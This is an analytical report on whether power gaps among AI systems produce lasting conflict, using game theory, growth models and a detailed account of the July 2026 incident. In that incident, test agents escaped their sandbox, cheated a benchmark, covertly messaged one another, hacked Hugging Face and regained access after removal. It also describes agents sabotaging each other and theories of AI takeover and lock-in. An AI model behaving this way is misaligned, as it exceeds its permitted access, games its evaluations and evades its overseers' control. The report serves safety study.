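# Power asymmetry among AI systems and whether it produces lasting conflict

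## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Power asymmetry among AI systems is a difference in power large enough that one system can impose terms which the others cannot impose in return. The subject matters more as companies put AI agents to work in large numbers. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs.) Suppose that a learning system gains the right to run programs on a thousand computers, while a rival, which another firm built for other purposes, has ten. One prediction about such a pair is that the gap will turn into a permanent inequality, and the inequality into a conflict that does not end. The prediction has four steps:

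1. An AI system gains control over other machines.
2. The resulting inequality lasts.
3. The inequality leads to conflict.
4. The conflict lasts.

Each step can hold while the next one fails. The larger system may lose its thousand computers within a week, because their owner withdraws access or because the rival rents two thousand of its own. It may keep them for years while the rival carries on with its ten and buys extra computing time when it runs short. Or the two may fight, but the fight may end the same day with one locked out for good. All the steps together are also less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time.

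### Power and control

Power is a system's ability to bring about outcomes even when others resist. It can come from computing resources, access rights, skill or allies. Skill alone gives little power. A model may write better code and plan further ahead than any other, but if it runs in a sealed test environment and can only return text, it depends on someone else to carry out its proposals.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of advantage: whether an actor can use an agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many agents the actor can run. Under quality, it highlights core intelligence and tool use, which is the ability to work with outside software, databases and physical devices. Tool use determines whether an agent can act in the world or only advise. The paper is about the people and firms that own agents, but the same distinctions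 apply to the agents themselves. The gaps can also change independently. For example, intelligence may become cheap while the owners of the large platforms still decide whose agents may connect to them.

Counting computers can also overstate a system's power. A thousand computers do not make a system a hundred times as powerful as ten do, since many copies of one agent tend to repeat each other's work. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the gains from adding near-identical agents fall off sharply. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the same difficulty in experiments where groups of agents built a computer game together over 12 hours. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, a smaller share of the agents' proposed changes made it into the common program, and for two older models the drop was steep. In an early version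 of the test, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their working copy of the code.

A system's power also depends on its allies. A hundred small systems with ten computers each match one system with a thousand if they act together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, cites today's denial-of-service attacks, in which many poorly equipped machines together send more traffic than defenders expect from any single attacker.

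A difference in power between two AI systems is an asymmetry only if one can impose terms on the other and the other cannot do the same. A system with a thousand computers would hardly have that advantage over one with nine hundred. It would also lack that advantage over a system with ten if those ten included the server that issues passwords for all the other computers, because the smaller system could then make demands of its own.

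Control over a machine is the ability to decide what a computer or another AI system does and to shut others out of that decision. In the opening case, the larger system has permission to run programs but cannot shut others out. If a cloud company owns the hardware and can switch it off, the company has control and the AI system is only a user. Sharp and colleagues describe a similar dependence among people who reach a model through its provider's servers. These people avoid the cost of running the hardware, but the provider controls their access and can change the model they rely on. An AI system that depends on someone else's hardware in this way has not yet completed the first step of the claim.

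### Conflict and subordination

In this report, conflict means action by which parties destroy, block or seize what the other has, leaving less in total than a settlement would. This is narrower than some usage in the field. Hammond and colleagues call an outcome conflict if the parties' goals partly overlap and one party could be made better off without making another worse off. Their definition covers war and lawsuits, but also the overfishing of a shared fishing ground where nobody attacks anyone. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as an outcome to which every party prefers some other outcome. All three definitions involve waste, which makes conflict between capable systems puzzling, since both could have had more.

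Unequal power does not by itself give AI systems anything to fight over. Suppose a manager agent assigns work to fifty helpers and can shut any of them down. The asymmetry is extreme, but helpers that pursue the manager's goal have no reason to resist. They can still get in each other's way, which is a problem of organisation. When Anthropic ran copies of its Claude model in parallel on one codebase, each copy claimed a task by writing a text file. If two copies claimed the same task, the software that stored the code forced the second to pick another.

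AI systems with the same design can also come into conflict. In a further Anthropic experiment, copies of one model with incompatible instructions for a single server sabotaged one another, and in many runs one copy ended the clash by revoking the others' access. The copies started as equals and became unequal through the conflict. This is the reverse of the order in the claim, so a fight between AI systems is not in itself evidence that unequal power causes fighting.

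Subordination is a stable arrangement in which the weaker party yields without fighting. It differs from the case of the manager and its helpers because the two sides' interests diverge. A mild version appeared in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the market's four parallel runs, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model as agent. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model as seller and $38 with the weaker. The deals still went through, and participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). The stakes were small and no agent could take goods by force, so the market is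 better evidence of what inequality looks like under enforced rules than of what happens without them.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports that other early studies also found that less capable agents predictably lose when they negotiate with more capable ones. Hammond and colleagues fear that stronger agents will persuade, out-negotiate and exploit weaker ones until "might makes right". That would be bad for the weak, but it could happen without lasting conflict.

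Lasting inequality and lasting conflict are separate predictions, because a permanent hierarchy may be peaceful and two equally powerful systems may fight for a very long time if neither can defeat the other. The number of powerful systems also matters. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, distinguishes a unipolar outcome, in which a single superintelligent system shapes the future, from a multipolar outcome with several such systems. A lead large enough to overcome all opposition, known as a decisive strategic advantage, would make a unipolar outcome more likely and might leave the leading system with no rival to fight.

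### Payoffs, equilibria and the disagreement point

The rest of the argument uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves a party's goals, and using one does not assume that the party has feelings. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. It may be good or terrible for everyone in it.

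*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) includes a simple game between an advanced AI and the human authorities, in which each can attack or stay peaceful. The game can have two equilibria, one in which both attack and one in which neither does. Which one occurs depends partly on expectations, because a player that expects an attack does best to attack too. If the AI's incentive to confront is strong enough, the only equilibrium is the one in which both attack.

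The same kind of game applies to two AI systems, A and B, that each choose whether to seize the other's computers. The table gives invented payoffs for three situations, with A's listed first.

| What happens | Equal strength | A stronger, B can survive yielding | A stronger, yielding ruins B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither grabs | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A grabs, B yields | 2, 0 | 5, 1 | 5, −1 |
| B grabs, A yields | 0, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
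| Both grab and fight | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

When A and B are equally strong, there are two equilibria, peace with a payoff of 3 each and a fight with 1 each. Once A is stronger, it does better by grabbing no matter what B does, and the peaceful equilibrium disappears. If B gets 1 by yielding and 0 by resisting, it yields. The result is subordination, which may be unfair but wastes nothing, since the payoffs still total 6. If yielding would take away everything B works for, leaving it with −1, B fights back. A then gets 2 and B gets 0, though both would have preferred 3 each. A could offer to hold back, but B would have no reason to believe the offer, since A gains by breaking it. Game theorists call this a commitment problem. The asymmetry is the same in both cases, and B's payoff from yielding determines whether it leads to subordination or conflict.

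The disagreement point is what each party would get if the two reached no settlement. Suppose systems A and B dispute a pool of 100 idle processors, and fighting would leave A with 70, leave B with 10, and destroy the other 20. The disagreement point is then 70 for A and 10 for B. Neither will accept less than that, but both would prefer any division that gives them more, such as 80 for A and 20 for B, to fighting. Greater power moves the disagreement point in A's favour, so A gets a larger share. It does not remove the 20 processors that the two sides save by settling, which is why explanations of fighting based on the bargaining model of war rely on something other than inequality itself.

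### Where the claim sits among the failures of multi-agent systems

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. The survey's own experiment paired a model trained on American driving rules with one trained on Indian rules. The two sets of rules tell drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Conflict occurs when agents have partly different goals and fail to cooperate. In a test where language models from 2024 or earlier shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. After German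 petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors.

The four-step claim belongs under conflict, though none of these examples depends on one party having more power than another. The survey also leaves out parties whose goals are completely opposed, because no settlement could benefit both. Two AI systems would fall under this exclusion if each wanted more computing power than the other, since any gain in rank for one would be a loss for its rival. They could still bargain if each simply wanted more computing power. Hammond and colleagues think purely opposed interests are fairly rare in the real world, but developers could create them by selecting agents for their ability to beat other agents.

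The survey calls this last possibility selection pressures, one of its seven risk factors. The others are information asymmetries, network effects, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency and multi-agent security. Multi-agent security affects how a system first gains control, since agents that act for others are also targets for takeover. Network effects can influence whether the gap widens. If agents prefer to deal with those that are already well connected, a pattern called preferential attachment, resources and influence may collect around a few of them. Feedback loops, which the survey counts among destabilising dynamics, can amplify or damp an early advantage, and can escalate a conflict faster than people can step in.

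Two of the factors bear most directly on whether unequal parties fight. A system that does not know its rival's strength or aims may demand too much and be refused. And if a system cannot bind itself, others may not believe its promises. Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that German fear of a rising Russia helped bring about the First World War, because Russia could not commit itself not to use its future strength. The danger in that example came from a shifting balance of power, and a wide but steady gap may be safer. The ability to make binding commitments has its own risks, since it makes threats as well as promises credible. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, add that skill at cooperation can be used to exclude outsiders, so a few systems that work well together may create an asymmetry between themselves and everyone else.

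Emergent agency is the appearance in a group of goals or abilities that no member has. It matters mainly for deciding who the parties to a conflict are. A thousand computers running copies of one model may act as a single system, or they may split into factions, in which case a rival with ten machines would be one faction among many.

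## How one AI system gains control over other machines

One AI system can gain control over other machines in at least four ways. People may set up one agent to direct others (delegation). A system may take access rights that belong to someone else (seizure). A system's messages may change what other agents do (influence). Or its owner may buy more computing power and run more copies (acquisition). Control includes the ability to shut others out, so for each route it matters who can take control back and how quickly.

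### Delegation

AI companies build delegation into their products. OpenAI trains its leading models to use a collaboration tool that lets them launch a few subagents, assign them parts of a task and exchange messages with them. People can also use delegation to hide what a task is for. William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other copies of Claude then carried out.

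The directing agent decides what its subagents do, but the company that runs them all can still intervene. How much it can control depends on where the agents work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. A single organisation that governs every agent can intervene everywhere. When several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, none of them can intervene everywhere. On the open internet, there is no central authority.

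Within one company, delegated control lasts until someone notices a problem and stops the program, which can be slow. OpenAI began building a tool to halt test runs across the whole company by type of agent or task only after a serious incident in July 2026. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Acquisition and the price of more agents

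An owner can also enlarge a system by paying for more of it. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models over six days to go through the records of the July incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that often managed large trees of subagents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the credits and, at the researchers' request, raised the limit on how fast they could use them, though it could just as easily have lowered it.

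Sharp and colleagues distinguish three sources of advantage that help to explain what such spending buys: the availability, quality and quantity of agents. For an agent to be available, it must be on sale, legal and technically possible to run where the user is, and the user must be able to afford it and know how to operate it. Quality includes intelligence, tool use, speed, reliability and disposition (an agent's behavioural tendencies). An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

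The most direct way to turn money into control is to run more copies of a model. Rivals can all rent the best model on the market, but a customer with a hundred times the budget can run up to a hundred times as many copies, all working on that customer's instructions. Sharp and colleagues compare this to directing a distributed workforce rather than using a better tool. Each copy can operate a different machine or try a different approach to the same problem. If a single attempt at a hard task succeeds 1 percent of the time, ten independent attempts produce at least one success about 10 percent of the time, and a thousand almost always do. The real advantage is smaller because copies of one model are not independent, but one success is enough if the copy that succeeds can share its solution with the rest.

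Several limited agents can also outperform a single more advanced one, particularly when they use different models, prompts or tools, according to research cited by Sharp and colleagues. High prices for large swarms could keep individuals and small organisations from gaining this advantage.

The model provider, the hardware owner and whoever pays the bills can each end this kind of control, often within minutes. Acquiring machines therefore gives power primarily to an owner.

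### Seizure in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. But they could all reach one server, which supplied software packages.

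The agents exploited flaws in that server to get onto the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and they used these and other flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one part of those systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

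No human directed the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

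The dates in OpenAI's account, and in the outside investigation for Hugging Face's response, show how long the agents kept what they took.

| What the agents gained | Start | How it ended | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on the package server | 26 June | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July | 9 days |
| Ability to run code on Hugging Face servers | 11 July | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July | 2 days |
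| Administrator rights on the rebuilt package server | 13 July | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July | 7 days |
| Administrator rights on an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | OpenAI closed the route and began a rebuild on 20 July | About 1 day |

Most of this time passed before the companies understood what was happening, after which the agents were removed fairly quickly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

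Access can outlast the agents that seized it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI's staff reported that all work with the original model's family had stopped by 23 July, but they found another copy of the model running on 29 July.

The agents' control was still incomplete, because they could give the package server orders but could not stop OpenAI from switching it off. They also took their access from companies run by people, not from a rival AI system. The clearest case of one AI system taking access from another remains Anthropic's experiment in which copies of Claude locked each other out of a server.

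### Influence among the agents

The agents could coordinate the attack because they had found a way to message each other. On 8 July, one of them discovered that it could create folders on the package server that other agents could see, and it wrote a request for help in a folder's name. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

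OpenAI traces this behaviour to training, where its models learn that working with other agents through the official tool is useful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes rare cases in which agents without that tool found other channels during training, and suggests that they were generalising from multi-agent training. Training then reinforced the use of these channels, and the more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became more frequent over one training run.

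Anderson reports that OpenAI also believes subagent training was an important reason agents deferred to each other. This is plausible, because subagents carry out assignments that other agents send them as messages. A model trained to do this may treat any message from another agent as an order. In one case, an agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead.

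Deference only partly explains why agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour for recruits, with several labels allowed per agent. Interest in the scorer appeared in 97 cases, and an assignment or a division of labour in 25. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, but a gap this wide suggests that most agents joined because they had the same problem to solve. Anderson adds that Claude agents also coordinated without permission in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and would like to know whether Anthropic trains its models in a similar way. Anderson would be less worried if the main cause were subagent training rather than a general strategy that models learn because it helps them succeed.

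No single agent controlled the group. The most prominent coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. This coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents took over assigning work. No coordinator could enforce an order. The agents developed signals such as HOLD and VETO, which worked only when others chose to respect them. One agent dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another vetoed it. Another complained that a peer had ignored its requests to pause. Some agents read the messages, judged the hacking unethical and stayed out of it.

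Influence followed resources to some extent. The prominent coordinator took over from an agent with the same task, which handed over its notes because the newcomer had much more budget left. The coordinator then appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit tried to delay its experiment by two hours, but apparently gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its promise. An agent with a very large budget also agreed to sacrifice its run, so a small budget was not the only reason agents yielded.

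An agent can end another's influence by ignoring its messages, and the owner of the channel can delete them, though in this case deletion did not work for long. Agents exchanged messages through the package server in May and June. OpenAI erased these when it rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, before the leaders of the response understood what they were. Two days later the agents had a new channel, which lasted until OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas on 20 July. OpenAI is now also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

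### Whether swarms become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of agents that escape control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. The argument has three parts:

- **Formation:** ambitious goals take more resources, so agents that have them are more likely to fail alone and to seek help.
- **Drift:** if agents in a swarm sometimes acquire new goals, those with the more ambitious ones have more reason to win others over.
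- **Selection:** when shutdowns or accidents remove some swarms, the more persistent and covert ones survive, and Anderson expects these to be more ambitious too.

The July incident gives this argument mixed support. Agents mostly looked for others after they got stuck, which fits the formation argument. But they got stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, and passing a test is not an ambitious goal. Anderson replies that more capable agents will get stuck mainly on ambitious goals. The message channel returned after OpenAI had wiped it, which fits the selection argument but is evidence of persistence more than of ambition. The evidence on drift counts against the argument because, as Anderson acknowledges, the swarm kept to the modest goal of getting past its test through days of activity and tens of thousands of messages.

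The swarm's methods did expand, and 66 of the 100 agents in the investigators' sample showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. A group of agents can evidently seize a great many machines while pursuing a small goal, so the first step of the claim does not depend on whether Anderson is right about ambition.

### Malware that evicted its rivals

Programs with no goals of their own have competed for control of machines. Mirai, malware that spread in 2016, searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. Once it was running on a device, it closed the services that others could use to log in remotely and shut down rival malware it found there. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices, which its operators used to flood websites with traffic. In one respect, Mirai controlled a camera more fully than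 OpenAI's agents controlled the package server, because it also kept competitors out.

Programs competed for control of machines both before and after Mirai. In 2004 the Netsky worm removed two competitors, Bagle and MyDoom, from the computers it infected, while the people who wrote Netsky and Bagle traded insults in their code. Hajime, which appeared soon after Mirai, spread to the same sorts of devices and blocked the ports that Mirai used. After one of Mirai's creators published its source code, other people built variants that competed with each other for devices.

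These programs, which neither learned nor wanted anything, evicted rivals because people seeking things such as money and reputation had written the instructions in advance. Those instructions were worth writing because a device was more useful to an operator who did not have to share it, evicting a rival took little code, and criminals who did not trust each other could not enforce an agreement to share. Two AI systems could end up in the same position if their owners told them to hold on to machines and remove competitors, even if the systems were equally powerful. A newly arrived copy of Mirai could evict its rival from a camera regardless of how many devices that rival held elsewhere.

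The owner of an infected camera could remove Mirai in seconds by restarting the camera, since the program stayed only in temporary memory. Few owners had reason to do so, because an infected camera usually kept working. After a restart, Mirai could return within minutes if the owner had not changed the password. OpenAI's first clean-up failed in a similar way. It removed the agents' access to the package server, but the rebuilt server had other flaws, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

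## Whether an early lead lasts

OpenAI's agents held what they seized for nine days at most, because the owners of the machines removed them. If nobody steps in, and one AI system is a few months ahead of a rival that develops in the same way, whether the inequality lasts depends on how power grows.

### Three laws of growth

If the leader's power at time *t* is P(t), a rival that lags by L has power P(t − L). The ratio of the leader's power to the rival's is P(t)/P(t − L).

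Under exponential growth, power rises by the same percentage in every period, as when a system spends a constant share of its earnings on new computers. If power doubles every nine months and the rival is three months behind, the leader keeps 2^(3/9), or about 1.26, times the rival's power as long as the growth continues. The absolute gap widens. For example, a leader with 1,260 computers to its rival's 1,000 will have 2,520 to 2,000 nine months later. But its relative advantage is the same, and a lead of this size would hardly let it impose terms.

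Nine months is a realistic doubling time for hardware, because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has doubled about that often since 2024. A single system could grow faster or slower than the industry, and over many years a small difference in growth rates matters more than a lag. If the leader's power doubled every eight months and the rival's every nine, the ratio of the leader's power to the rival's would double every six years.

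Growth is faster than exponential if extra power raises the percentage rate of growth. An AI system that does AI research might grow like this, since each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. In a simple model with dP/dt = P² and a starting power of 1, the leader's power is P(t) = 1/(1 − t). A rival that follows the same path 0.1 time units later has power 1/(1.1 − t), so the ratio of the leader's power to the rival's is (1.1 − t)/(1 − t), which rises from 1.2 at time 0.5 to 11 at time 0.99. At time 1 the leader's power would be infinite. Since that is impossible, some limit must stop the growth earlier, and the outcome depends on whether the leader can disable its rival before reaching that limit.

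A ceiling on power has the opposite effect. Suppose power at first doubles every nine months but cannot exceed 100 times its starting level, because chips or electricity run out. If the rival is three months behind, the ratio of the leader's power to the rival's starts near 1.26 and shrinks towards 1 as the leader slows down and the rival catches up.

| How power grows | Lag | Early ratio | Later | Later still |
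|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, doubling every 9 months | 3 months | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| In proportion to the square of power | 0.1 | 1.2 (time 0.5) | 2 (time 0.9) | 11 (time 0.99) |
| Towards a ceiling of 100 times the start | 3 months | 1.26 | 1.13 (5 years) | 1.00 (10 years) |

More generally, suppose each system's power grows at a rate proportional to its current power raised to some exponent. If one system stays a fixed time behind another, the ratio of the leader's power to the follower's grows when the exponent is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that returns to intelligence are sublinear, which would put the exponent below 1. A self-improving system would then probably not double its abilities fast enough to leave its rivals behind.

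### When the leader takes machines from its rival

In these models the rival is free to keep growing, but the result changes if the leader can take the rival's machines. Suppose the leader has 1,260 computers and the rival has 1,000, and each month the leader seizes a number of the rival's computers equal to 5 percent of its own total. It takes 63 in the first month and 66 in the second. After twelve months the rival has none. Buying new computers does not save the rival if both sides expand at the same percentage rate.

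Fighting back delays the rival's loss but doesn't prevent it. If the rival also seizes an amount equal to 5 percent of its own holdings from the leader each month, the gap between them grows by 10 percent a month, and the rival loses everything in 23 months. Seizure can therefore turn a modest lead that would otherwise be stable into a complete one.

The calculation assumes that a system with more computers can seize proportionally more. That assumption would be wrong if the rival's remaining machines were well defended, or if their owners took them back as quickly as OpenAI and Hugging Face did once they understood what was happening. The calculation also doesn't show whether the leader would attack at all, which depends on its lag and on how well each side can defend itself.

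### Decisive strategic advantage

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as enough technological and other advantages to dominate the world completely. Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the leader was typically ahead by a few months to a few years. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader may complete it before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and perhaps none of them will gain a decisive lead.

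The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the fast version since a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson argues that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which are found by many different parties and spread through trade and copying. To overtake everyone else, a single project would need to improve faster than the rest of the world combined, which Hanson considers very unlikely.

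*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) answers a similar objection with a simple model. Each project either publishes an innovation or keeps it private, and it can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ten projects each publish half of their innovations. The leader makes 12 a month and the other nine make 10 each. Every project can then use 51 new public innovations a month, plus 6 private ones for the leader or 5 for each rival. The leader therefore gains one innovation a month on each rival, even though the rivals together produce 90 of the 102.

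This answers the objection that a leader must out-innovate the world, but the lead is very small. If all ten start from nothing, the ratio stays at 57 to 56. A runaway lead requires that a project with more innovations also find new ones faster, an assumption Kokotajlo adds only in words. So the argument also depends on the law of growth.

Kokotajlo uses the history of war to estimate how large a lead would give a decisive advantage. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could probably have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 years would give the same advantage, and at 100 times faster, 0.3 years would be enough. Kokotajlo estimates a chance of at least 30 percent that one project or AI system would gain a decisive advantage in such a world, but warns that the case rests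 on historical analogy.

Much depends on whether the leader can keep its discoveries secret for that long. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home and failed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, but took four more years to build its own. Kokotajlo expects AI projects to leak less than whole economies do.

Weaker projects could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo thinks this would be difficult because AI research relies on a few talented people talking face to face. This might be less of an obstacle for AI systems, which could share research by sending each other files. They would still need to trust each other, and one member could keep its best work private.

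### Why an AI system's dominance could be permanent

An AI system that dominates the others might keep its position for an unusually long time. Human hierarchies erode in part because rulers die and depend on officials who can turn against them. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by highly capable AI could avoid these weaknesses and pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. Writers on the subject call this lock-in, which Holden Karnofsky describes on his blog Cold Takes as a state in which features of society, such as who is in power, stay fixed indefinitely.

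The argument starts with the fact that computers can copy a trained AI model exactly, whereas a ruler's heir is a different person. Suppose each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of a fault at a given position. The odds that two or more fail at that position in the same year are about three in a trillion, and comparing the copies corrects any single fault. Keeping the copies far apart also protects the system from a fire or a local attack.

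The stored file could also keep the system's goals stable. If the system suspected that years of experience had changed its aims, it could run an older copy, compare the two copies' decisions and restore the older one if they differed. It could also assign copies of itself to watch its subjects constantly, without relying on human police.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that advanced AI would be much better at prediction, so those in power would be less likely to lose it by mistake. It also considers a world in which defence is permanently easier than attack. If groups settled different star systems and nobody could conquer a defended one, the original division could last indefinitely. This defensive advantage would protect weak groups as well as strong ones, so a rival with ten well-defended computers could keep them indefinitely even if the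 leader had a thousand.

The case for lock-in has gaps that matter especially for AI systems. Exact copying preserves a model, but two copies may act differently when they have different instructions or experiences, as in Anthropic's server experiment. A dominant system would have to keep its copies' aims and instructions consistent, as well as their files. Because a model can be copied exactly, a rival that stole its file would have the whole model at once, whereas a country that recruits an enemy's scientist gains only that person's knowledge.

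Finnveden and colleagues make an exception for worldwide catastrophes and for intelligent action against the institution, and a capable rival could take such action. They explain how a system could stay dominant once it had no serious rivals, but not how a lead of a few months would become dominance. Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible but called it a weak point in a larger argument about the importance of this century.

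### Forces that close the gaps

AI companies that are behind catch up partly by following the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. They can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. They can also copy published techniques, wait for training data to become cheaper, or steal a leader's secrets or its model.

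The article reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation cuts the lead of the top American AI companies over their Chinese counterparts by roughly 6.5 months. The American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. An advantage that large gives a lead of only about a year because each further improvement needs several times as much computing power as the one before.

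A follower that learns mostly from the leader's outputs has difficulty overtaking it. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies delayed their releases by six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. Such imitation tends to keep the follower behind by a fixed amount of time. If power grows exponentially, a fixed lag keeps the ratio between the leader's power and the follower's constant, so imitation can preserve a moderate inequality as well as limit it.

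Leaders are trying to make imitation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who harvest outputs to train other models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data such customers collect by 90 to 99 percent. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. But customers can still record what an agent does when it edits files or runs tests on their computers, and use that record for training.

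Falling prices also help followers. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that a given level of performance becomes 13 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a company that waits four months pays less than half as much for the same result. The estimate comes from one science test, and prices for long, complicated tasks may fall at a different rate. Lower prices help the leader too, and if both sides can buy 13 times as many copies for the same money, the ratio between their numbers of copies stays the same.

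Shortages of chips and electricity can impose a ceiling that shrinks leads. Growth in the computing capacity added each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But a shortage reduces inequality only if it affects the leader at least as much as the follower, and most chips go to the countries already ahead. The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. Some hardware still reaches China despite sales restrictions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips there through Malaysia.

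Other forces widen gaps among the companies and people who use agents. Sharp and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a dominant firm's data improves its agents, better agents attract more users, and those users generate more data. Publishing a model removes one obstacle for smaller rivals, but they still need computers and engineers to use it well.

### Gaps between leading models in late 2026

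OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many different tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has stayed on top for even four months. In mid-2026, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median stay of about seven weeks. A model can lose first place to its own maker's next release, so these short stays overstate how quickly rival companies catch up.

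Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on 9 November 2026 with a score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, five points are worth roughly four months of progress. But OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index before the end of the month, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

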